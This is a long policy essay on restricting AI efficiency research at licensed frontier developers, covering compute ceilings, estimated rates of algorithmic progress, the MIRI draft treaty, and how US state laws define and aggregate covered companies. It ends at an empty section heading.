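# Restricting AI Efficiency Research by Who Does It: Rules for Licensed Frontier Developers

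## Compute limits, efficiency research and frontier licences

An actor-based restriction on AI efficiency research is a proposed kind of rule that would limit certain research at the companies building the most powerful AI systems and leave everyone else free to do it. Efficiency research reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability, or increases the capability that a given amount of computing can produce. The proposal responds to a problem with a better-known one, a legal limit on the computing that anyone may use to train an AI model. Because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit allows stronger models every year, so some people who favour such limits would also restrict the research. They have said much less about who should be subject to that restriction.

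### Training compute and the compute ceiling

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist mostly of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using large amounts of text, images or other data, until the network does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, have taken more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The total depends on the training algorithm, the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developer reuses that data.

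Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier for governments to control than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can withhold them. Computing operations are easy to count and report, and only a handful of firms control key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to restrict because people can copy them very easily. Efficiency research mostly produces algorithms and know-how, so its results are harder to control than compute.

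A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the number of operations that a developer may use to train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a full version, in which states prohibit training above a threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production and verify one another's compliance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team has drafted an example international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. He asks how governments could keep the option of stopping AI development, but points out that a government wanting only to slow or steer it would need largely the same machinery. He prefers controls on training to controls on use because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a few chips can run the finished product.

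### Two kinds of efficiency gain

Some efficiency gains come from better network design. Until about 2017 the usual network for text was the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, compares all the words of a passage with one another directly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes an experiment in which researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but no run in the experiment exceeded 10¹⁸ operations, and the essay treats the extrapolation with some suspicion.

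Researchers often express efficiency gains as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer who uses 10²⁵ operations with methods four times as efficient as last year's gets about as capable a model as 4 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced last year.

Other gains come from software that does the same mathematics faster. One example is FlashAttention, a routine that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. A Transformer compares every word with every other word, which produces a table of numbers too large for the chip's small, fast memory. Ordinary code writes the table to slower memory and reads it back, leaving much of the chip idle in the meantime. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never stores the whole table. The answer is the same apart from rounding. The routine performs slightly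 more operations because it recomputes some values, but the run takes less time on the same chips.

This second kind of gain, from faster software, does not change a legal ceiling counted in operations, but it lets more groups reach that ceiling, and sooner. A group with a modest cluster can finish in one month a run that used to take two. Barnett's regime leaves small clusters unmonitored on the assumption that nobody can train a dangerous model on them, and faster software weakens that assumption. A research rule meant only to protect the ceiling could therefore leave work like FlashAttention alone, but a rule also meant to protect the limit on cluster size would have to cover it.

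### How fast a ceiling wears away

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will need *C* / *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. With a *g* of 3, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and less than 10²⁵ about a month later. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations that blocked this model when the law took effect would then no longer block it. A developer who always trains at exactly the ceiling would, after two years, be building models that needed 9 × 10²⁵ operations at the start.

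The result then depends on the rate, which nobody knows well. Barnett gives a published range of 3 to 60 times per year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that refine the model. For each of several levels on a composite benchmark, the MIRI study found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them over time. The average of the slopes, weighted by judgement, was about 60 times per year, and the median was 16. In the Epoch AI essay, written since, Ho's best guess for all stages of training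 together is about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly rate | What it describes | Compute for a 10²⁶ model after one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10× | Best guess, all training (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 16× | Catch-up, median slope (MIRI) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
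| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

All of these numbers are doubtful, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. Ho concedes that one of his own papers falsely assumed that every laboratory had equally good software, and that correcting for this might make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. He also suspects that most of the measured gain comes from better data, and that new algorithms contribute less than the term "algorithmic progress" implies.

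The measurements also come from a period without a compute ceiling. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached, and part of it probably comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. Under a ceiling that held everywhere, there would be no new, larger models to train small ones on, although older models from above the ceiling could still serve as teachers if the law let people keep running them, as Barnett's regime would. Gains that grow with the size of the training run, like the Transformer's, would stop growing once runs stopped getting larger. A ceiling would also hamper some of the research directly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a literature survey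 and small-scale tests in which the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. From this evidence, I think erosion under a working ceiling would be nearer the low end of the range than the high end, but even at the low end, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in compute in about two years.

A regulator can respond to efficiency gains by lowering the ceiling each year, but this gets harder over time. If efficiency improves 3-fold per year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within five years, and if it improves 10-fold per year, to 10²⁰. Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, but a ceiling that falls this fast would eventually restrict it. Barnett argues that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model,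 governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

This is the case for pairing the compute ceiling with a limit on research. Barnett thinks some restriction on research would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves its exact scope open. The example agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 limits both the scale of training and certain AI research.

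### What a frontier licence would be

A licence is permission that a company must hold before it acts, and the regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it or take it away. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed standards for frontier models, registration and reporting duties, and ways to secure compliance. One way they considered to secure compliance was to license the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but also warned about the risk of stifling innovation.

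Unlike licences, transparency and audit laws let a company go ahead with its model but require it to give the state or the public information about the model. New York's RAISE Act is typical. From 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large frontier developers must be registered with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration gives the state a list of developers but does not certify that they are fit to train models. Since January 2026, California has required published frameworks and incident reports, which are due within 15 days. Illinois has a similar law with independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the field.

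A licence can set conditions on how its holder works, and these could include a limit on efficiency research. Licensing would also provide a list of the organisations that the limit binds. Organisations on the list are covered developers, and any university, startup, individual or foreign organisation not on it is an uncovered group.

### The law as of early December 2026

No frontier developer in the United States needs a licence to train or release a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an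 "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The clause limits what officials may do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. By mid-October, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* appeared, Congress had not passed any federal AI law.

The bill that comes closest to a licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department had staff and rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that nobody could train, modify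 or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold each year. Even if training efficiency improved only threefold a year, the threshold would be three times too high just before each adjustment. After the pause, companies would need government authorisation, which could be withdrawn, to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House and Senate versions are both in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

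Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's proposal to charter AI companies much as banks are chartered. A company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. Jayapal has not introduced the proposal as a bill, and it does not yet define "AI company".

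Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that stops well short of licensing. CNA, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very large harm, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Of all these ideas, this comes closest to a limit on research, since much of the work of building a successor is research. But it would govern which tools a developer may use and when, so a team could keep looking for more efficient training methods with its older models during the wait.

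None of the frontier AI laws now in force in the United States restricts efficiency research. The proposals above, as their sponsors and the press describe them, don't single it out either. The Sanders and Casar bill would still stop some of it, because its pause covers experiments on models above the threshold, but it would allow smaller experiments, where a good deal of efficiency work starts.

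### Topic or organisation

A legislature that wanted to close this gap could adopt a content-based rule, which would restrict research by subject and bind anyone who works on it. The restricted subject would be hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and says that without a clear definition he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica is cautious about new regulation in general, but the problem does not depend on that view. Efficiency research is also hard to define, because a routine like FlashAttention speeds up both a frontier model and a hospital's image classifier.

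A restriction on efficiency research could apply to particular research topics or to particular organisations. An actor-based rule, which applies to organisations, would bind covered developers but leave other groups free to study any topic, including methods that make the compute limit less effective.

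## What a rule by actor settles and what it still has to define

An actor-based rule on efficiency research has three parts. The trigger is the test that makes a company a covered developer, such as a level of yearly spending. The reach is the set of activities the rule covers: the company's own research, research it funds or contracts out, and methods or know-how others transfer to it. The prohibited conduct is what the company may not do within that reach. A complete rule might read: "A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI may not carry out, pay for or bring in research on more efficient training."

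The trigger is the easiest part to write. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion last year, or plans to this year, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". It defines that phrase to include work meant to train advanced models on large, varied data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Even the trigger therefore depends on a description of research, but this does little harm, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on such work meets the threshold however its accountants classify a disputed $200 million. When the description is part of the prohibited conduct, the same kind of dispute determines whether a project is lawful or an offence.

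### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The fullest attempt to say which AI research a law should forbid comes from a content-based proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the MIRI treaty. It would oblige every member state to prohibit certain research by anyone within its jurisdiction, whether a company, a university or a hobbyist. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine checks on compliance, and it lists four kinds:

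- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would greatly raise capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems";
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Efficiency research falls mostly under training methods, and the word "dramatically" leaves much of it unrestricted. According to the drafters' notes on the article, however, the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including better algorithms for inference (running a finished model).

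Article VIII permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. So a team that improved its drug-discovery model by finding a better way to train all models would lose the exemption. The article has no similar exemption for safety research. Another article lets the treaty's technical body authorise training runs for safety evaluations, but that is an exception to the limits on training, not to the limits on research.

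The technical body's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited categories. Member states would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would ban prohibited research. The article does not specify which work belongs in which category. According to MIRI's *Summary*, representatives of each member state would staff the division, which would keep the categories up to date. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a category's boundary immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

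Paragraph 4 forbids member states to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, and lists the ways they might do so: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The drafters made the list long so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries, as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. An actor-based rule would need only part of this list. It should cover funding, procuring, hosting and supervising, because a covered developer could use them to get research done elsewhere. A university could still teach and publish whatever it liked.

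### What naming the company leaves open

If a legislature chooses the actor-based approach and the trigger covers five companies, the regulator deals with five organisations instead of thousands, and nobody else has to ask whether a project is legal.

The five companies still need to know what the rule forbids. Each of them serves customers, trains models, tests them for safety, fixes faults and writes ordinary software. The legislature is willing to license the companies, so it presumably does not want to stop all of that. It therefore has to describe the activities it does want to stop. That description is a content definition, which the actor-based approach seemed to avoid. Changing "nobody may do efficiency research" to "no covered developer may do efficiency research" binds fewer people but leaves "efficiency research" as vague as before.

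In one respect, a vague definition of efficiency research matters more inside frontier developers, because much of their technical work is close to any line a regulator would draw, while most machine learning elsewhere is far from it. But a mistake also does less harm. An overbroad definition burdens five rich companies that can ask the regulator for a ruling, and leaves the rest of the field alone. An actor-based rule therefore still needs a definition, but it can be rougher than the one a content-based rule needs.

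The people who have thought most about research restrictions have mostly postponed deciding which research to restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from the MIRI treaty and leaves open which research the treaty should forbid, as does Barnett's work on compute limits. Scher does say that after such an agreement companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could go on serving their existing models. Most of what a regulator would have to classify falls between those two activities.

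A legislature could fill the gap by banning all machine learning research at the company, banning a defined class of research, capping the amount of research, or freezing the methods the company may use.

### Banning all machine learning research

A total research ban is easier to define than a ban on one class of research, and it burdens the company far more. A covered developer could still sell its existing models, but it could not improve them, correct their faults by further training, or study whether they were safe.

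A ban that also stopped safety research would give up the reduction in risk that such research brings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier laboratory that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, the danger from AI systems already in use falls during a pause in capability research only because safety knowledge keeps growing. In Gan's example, a year of safety research using 5% of the laboratory's compute reduces the monthly risk of catastrophe at any later capability level by almost two-thirds. Gan fitted that figure to a scenario and did not measure it, so the true benefit may differ.

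Even a total ban needs a defined scope. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty's definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition, and large technology companies have many systems of both kinds. The regulator must also distinguish research from maintenance. A team that retrains a recommendation system every week on new data, using the same method, is arguably doing maintenance.

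If the licence allows the company to train new models below the compute ceiling, a ban on all research and development would forbid that training unless the law exempted training by known methods. With that exemption, the ban would come close to a method freeze.

### Banning a defined class of research

A ban on efficiency research alone would let the company keep its products and most of its safety work, but it would leave the regulator with the most to define. The regulator could define efficiency research by subject, purpose or effect.

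A subject list would name areas of work. Scher and colleagues' definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes network architectures, optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights), data curation, and ways of dividing a training run among many chips. Engineers could easily tell whether their work was on such a list. But it would cover most of what a team building a frontier model does, including work that doesn't improve efficiency.

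A purpose test would depend on what the researchers were trying to achieve, but the company writes the project plans and could describe the same experiments as work on reliability. An effect test would depend on whether a method makes training cheaper, which is what the legislature cares about, but nobody knows that until the team has run the experiments. Scher raises this difficulty about a scheme in which developers would register research plans in advance, saying that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

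An effect test also needs a threshold, and small gains compound. Twelve improvements that each make training 1.1 times as efficient together make it 3.1 times as efficient, which is about a year's progress at the lowest published rate. Yet no one would call any one of them dramatic. The regulator would have to count a company's gains together over the year, and the company could dispute how they combine.

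Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a legislature could describe dangerous algorithms in advance, and they warn that the attempt might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. That risk comes mainly from narrow definitions. Unlike a rule against work on optimisers, a rule against a particular unpublished trick would reveal that the trick works.

The treaty's controlled category would help here. A regulator could let a project whose classification is unclear go ahead under monitoring, then classify it once there were results. It could do this project by project with only a few covered developers, but that would be unworkable for a whole field.

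### Capping research compute or staff

A compute cap limits how much research a company does but lets it choose the topics. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes a cap on the total operations that a developer may use in a given period. If the cap covers all of the company's computing, the regulator doesn't have to define research, but the company must ration its customers' use. If the cap covers only research, the regulator has to separate research from serving customers, and both run on the same chips.

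Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the problems that already arise in counting training compute, which a research cap would also face. A company may use one model to write training data for another, a run may crash and restart from an earlier point, or a model may keep learning while customers use it. These problems have workable solutions, and once the regulator has chosen them, it can apply them to every project without asking what the project is about.

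The main weakness of a compute cap is that a lot of efficiency research needs very little compute. According to Scher's summary, Barnett found that developers produced about half of the innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. In total operations, the equivalent threshold is about 10²¹, or one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ training run. Even a cap at that level would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

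That count weights every innovation equally, but some matter much more than others. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale. A company under a tight cap could still come up with ideas but would find it harder to learn which ones were worth using. So a cap probably slows research by more than the share of innovations it rules out would suggest, though nobody has measured by how much.

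To stay effective as a company adds chips, a cap on research compute would have to be a fixed number of operations rather than a share of the company's compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so cutting research compute to a quarter would halve the pace. He also assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months. On those assumptions, a rule that cut research from 50% of a company's compute to 12.5% would lose its effect within a year, because the company would have four times as many chips.

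A cap on staff is cruder. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and report a common belief that only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier development. A company told to cut its staff would keep those researchers. The regulator would also have to define who counts as a researcher, which is difficult when the same engineer may work on a product one month and a training method the next. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. A staff cap would give companies a further reason to hand research to AI.

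### Freezing methods

Under a method freeze, a covered developer may train models only with methods on an approved or dated list. The MIRI treaty's version is the AI Technique Whitelist. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would then check that the code used only listed techniques. The technical body would also pre-approve a set of small changes that the developer could make during the run.

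Under a freeze, the regulator doesn't have to predict which inventions will be dangerous, because anything not on the list is forbidden. But it must decide how detailed the entries should be. An entry that just says "Transformer" would allow thousands of variations, many of them more efficient than the original. An entry that fixed every setting would stop a developer from adapting its code to a new chip. Scher describes a similar review, in which inspectors would check that each algorithm is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Deciding what is irrelevant requires a judgement about content, although a narrower one than a full ban would need.

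The freeze blocks every improvement, including those that make models safer, until the regulator adds it to the list. If the regulator is slow, the losses could be large. The freeze also stops the developer from adding outside ideas to its training code, which a ban on in-house research would allow.

On its own, a freeze forbids only the use of new methods. The treaty's Whitelist applies above 10²² operations, so a developer bound only by the Whitelist could keep inventing methods, test them in smaller runs and save them until the freeze ended. The treaty also bans research. A legislature that wanted to prevent this stockpiling would need a similar ban and would have to define the research it covered.

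### Two cases inside one company

Two invented cases show how the four forms would work. In one, an engineer rewrites a serving kernel, the routine that does the heaviest arithmetic when a finished model answers customers. The new version gives the same answers in half the time, and the company cuts its prices. In the other, a safety team builds a filter that removes training examples that teach a model to deceive. Models trained on the filtered data are more honest and reach the same capability with a third fewer operations.

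| Form of prohibition | Faster serving kernel | Safety filter that makes training cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all machine learning research | Forbidden if kernel work counts as machine learning | Forbidden |
| Ban on efficiency research | Depends on the definition | Allowed under a purpose test, forbidden under an effect test |
| Cap on research compute or staff | Allowed | Allowed within the cap |
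| Method freeze | Allowed for serving; use in training needs a listing | Research allowed; use in a large run needs a listing |

The kernel looks like ordinary product work, but it could also speed up research. Training runs the model forward before adjusting its weights, so parts of the new code may work there too. A developer that trains a model on its own output, or by having it attempt tasks, spends part of the run generating output, as a serving system does.

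The kernel also frees chips. Gan assumes a baseline in which capability research takes 50% of the company's compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If serving became twice as fast and demand stayed the same, the company could move 22.5 percentage points of its compute to capability research, increasing research compute by 45%. On Gan's square-root assumption, research would then go about 20% faster. The gain would be smaller if lower prices attracted more customers.

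It is unclear whether Article VIII covers the kernel. The text restricts methods that reduce the resources needed to develop a system, while the kernel reduces the cost of running one. But the drafters' notes include advances in inference algorithms in the progress that the prohibition must cover. Elsewhere, the drafters define the methods used to create frontier models to exclude those that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting. If the Whitelist followed that definition, the kernel would not need a listing until somebody used it in a training run.

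A research cap handles the kernel best, because the regulator does not have to classify it. However many chips the kernel frees, the company may not exceed its research allowance. The regulator should count the allowance in operations rather than chip-hours. If the kernel also worked in training, the company could do more research with each chip-hour, and so more research in total without exceeding a cap set in chip-hours.

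The safety filter is a harder case, because the team built it for safety but it also makes training cheaper. Article VIII does not exempt safety work, so the regulator could prohibit further work on the filter if it judged the saving dramatic. The treaty would have each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries like this one. The safety team would report the filter through that channel, and the company's models would stay less honest than the filter could make them.

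Teams that expected this outcome would have a reason not to measure training costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan find the same bad incentive in laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties, since these laws reward developers for not looking for those properties.

The legislature could exempt safety research, but the company decides what to call its teams and could classify its data efficiency work as safety research. For the filter, that label would be accurate. A compute cap raises the same question of whether to exempt safety. An exemption gives the company a reason to relabel other work. Without one, safety and capability teams would compete for one limited budget, and commercial pressure would probably favour capability.

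Under a method freeze, the regulator would decide about the filter after the team had measured its effects. It could list the filter and lower the compute ceiling for any run that used it. Because the filter cuts the operations needed by a third, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would become about 6.7 × 10²⁴ for those runs. The public would get the more honest models, and developers could not use the saving to build stronger ones. This works only if the saving at full scale matches what the team measured in its tests, and the regulator would probably have to rely on the company for that number.

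## Deciding which developers are covered

These prohibitions bind no one until a statute defines which developers are covered. The definition could depend on how much a company spends on AI research, how much it earns, or how much compute it has used to train a model. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois combine revenue with training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue that regulation should apply to companies rather than models, favour a trigger such as research spending.

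### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the risks of frontier AI in general, not about efficiency research. They leave open how strict the rules should be, and mention options from disclosure duties to the kind of supervision nuclear power plants face.

Their argument starts with the weakness of training compute as a trigger. A law that uses it relies on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable model. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 weakened that assumption because it works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less compute to train than the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A compute threshold can also cover too much, because compute gets cheaper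 and ordinary models eventually cross any fixed threshold. A late amendment to SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by adding a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

A legislature could instead target dangerous capabilities or algorithms directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think targeting capabilities is premature, since researchers disagree about which ones are dangerous and how to measure them. Such capabilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Algorithms are no easier to target. If a company guarded a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state stole it, a law about models would not cover that failure. A law about dangerous algorithms might, but its drafters would have to describe methods that nobody has invented yet, or describe one company's secret method without revealing it.

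Companies are easier to describe than models. By one count, five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The list of firms and the size of their budgets change much more slowly than the models do, and a legislator without technical training can understand both. A high spending threshold also exempts startups and lets the government's few AI experts focus on the companies that matter most.

The paper also compares AI with banking and medicine. American law mostly regulates drugs one product at a time, and a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own controls fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. If a developer uses a faulty model to build its next models or to watch for intruders,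 the fault can spread to everything else the company runs.

The objection to compute thresholds is stronger for a rule on efficiency research, because a company that is better at such research needs less compute and can more easily stay under the threshold. The banking comparison is weaker, because it concerns dangers from how a firm runs its own systems. A new training method weakens a compute ceiling equally whether a large company or a graduate student discovers it.

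### The triggers in state law

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original run. A frontier developer is a person, including a company, that has trained such a model or started to. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only a large frontier developer must also write and follow a safety framework. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

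This wording comes from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it almost word for word. The Illinois governor signed that state's act in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

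New York's act originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature replaced this spending test with the revenue test before the act took effect. A developer that had trained frontier models entirely on investors' money could have met the old test, but it cannot meet the new one unless it has an affiliate with enough revenue.

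Some smaller differences would matter if a legislature copied these definitions into a research rule:

- California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. Illinois covers a person who "trains" one, so a company that stopped making large runs might eventually drop out.
- New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's act has no such clause.
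- New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions. California has no university exemption.

Congress has not replaced any of these tests. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November one of its two sponsors released an outline, without the full text, under which more protective state laws would survive. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still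 described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), expect the new Congress to take up AI but find it unclear how.

### Treating linked companies as one

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might evade a spending trigger by dividing its research budget among several legal entities so that none spent more than $1 billion. They argue that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this, and name four legal techniques from other fields. They also expect attempts to be obvious, because so few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier. The paper does not examine the techniques in detail, and some suit a licensing trigger much better than others.

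Common control is a test from banking law. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or controls the election of most of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find, after a hearing, that a company has a controlling influence over the bank's management or policies. The first two conditions are easy to check in advance, and the third covers arrangements designed to avoid them.

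Labour law uses the integrated enterprise test to decide whether separate companies are really one employer. Courts consider whether the companies have shared operations, common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. No single factor is decisive. The main federal law against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 workers, so two sister companies with ten each may be covered if the test combines them. A developer that splits its research budget between companies poses a very similar problem, although a research rule would replace control of labour relations with control of the research programme.

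Veil piercing lets a creditor collect a company's debts from its owner. Courts usually allow this only if the owner treated the company as an extension of itself, for example by mixing its own money with the company's, and if treating the two as separate would produce fraud or injustice. Courts decide this after the harm has happened, which is too late for a licensing law, because a company needs to know beforehand whether it must have a licence. The fourth technique, substantive consolidation, pools the assets and debts of related companies in bankruptcy and has the same drawback.

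The state laws already apply a common-control test through their affiliate clause. The clause closely follows the wording of federal securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. None of the state acts includes that definition in its list of terms, so it is unclear whether investors count as affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors. Suppose a cloud company holds 30% of a startup in non-voting shares and supplies all its chips. The banking law's 25% test would not count this holding, because the shares carry no votes, but a regulator could argue that the cloud company controls the startup by contract.

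The acts also add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to train it further, the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10²⁶ itself, and the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person used. New York and Illinois could treat the two as a group acting in concert. California's attorney general would have to rely on SB 53's general instruction that courts construe the act liberally.

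A research rule would have to bind a developer's affiliates as well as count their money. The state laws place their duties on the company that trained the model. If a research prohibition did the same, a developer could move its efficiency team to a sister company and continue the work there. The sample wording in Ball and Ramakrishnan refers only to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so it would also need the states' clause on affiliates.

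Regulators also need to find out who owns each company. New York and Illinois require a privately held large frontier developer to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former holders from the past five years. But only companies that already count as large have to file the list, so a developer that avoided that status by splitting itself up would not have to. A licensing law could fix this by requiring ownership statements from any company that reaches, say, half the threshold.

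### Five invented cases

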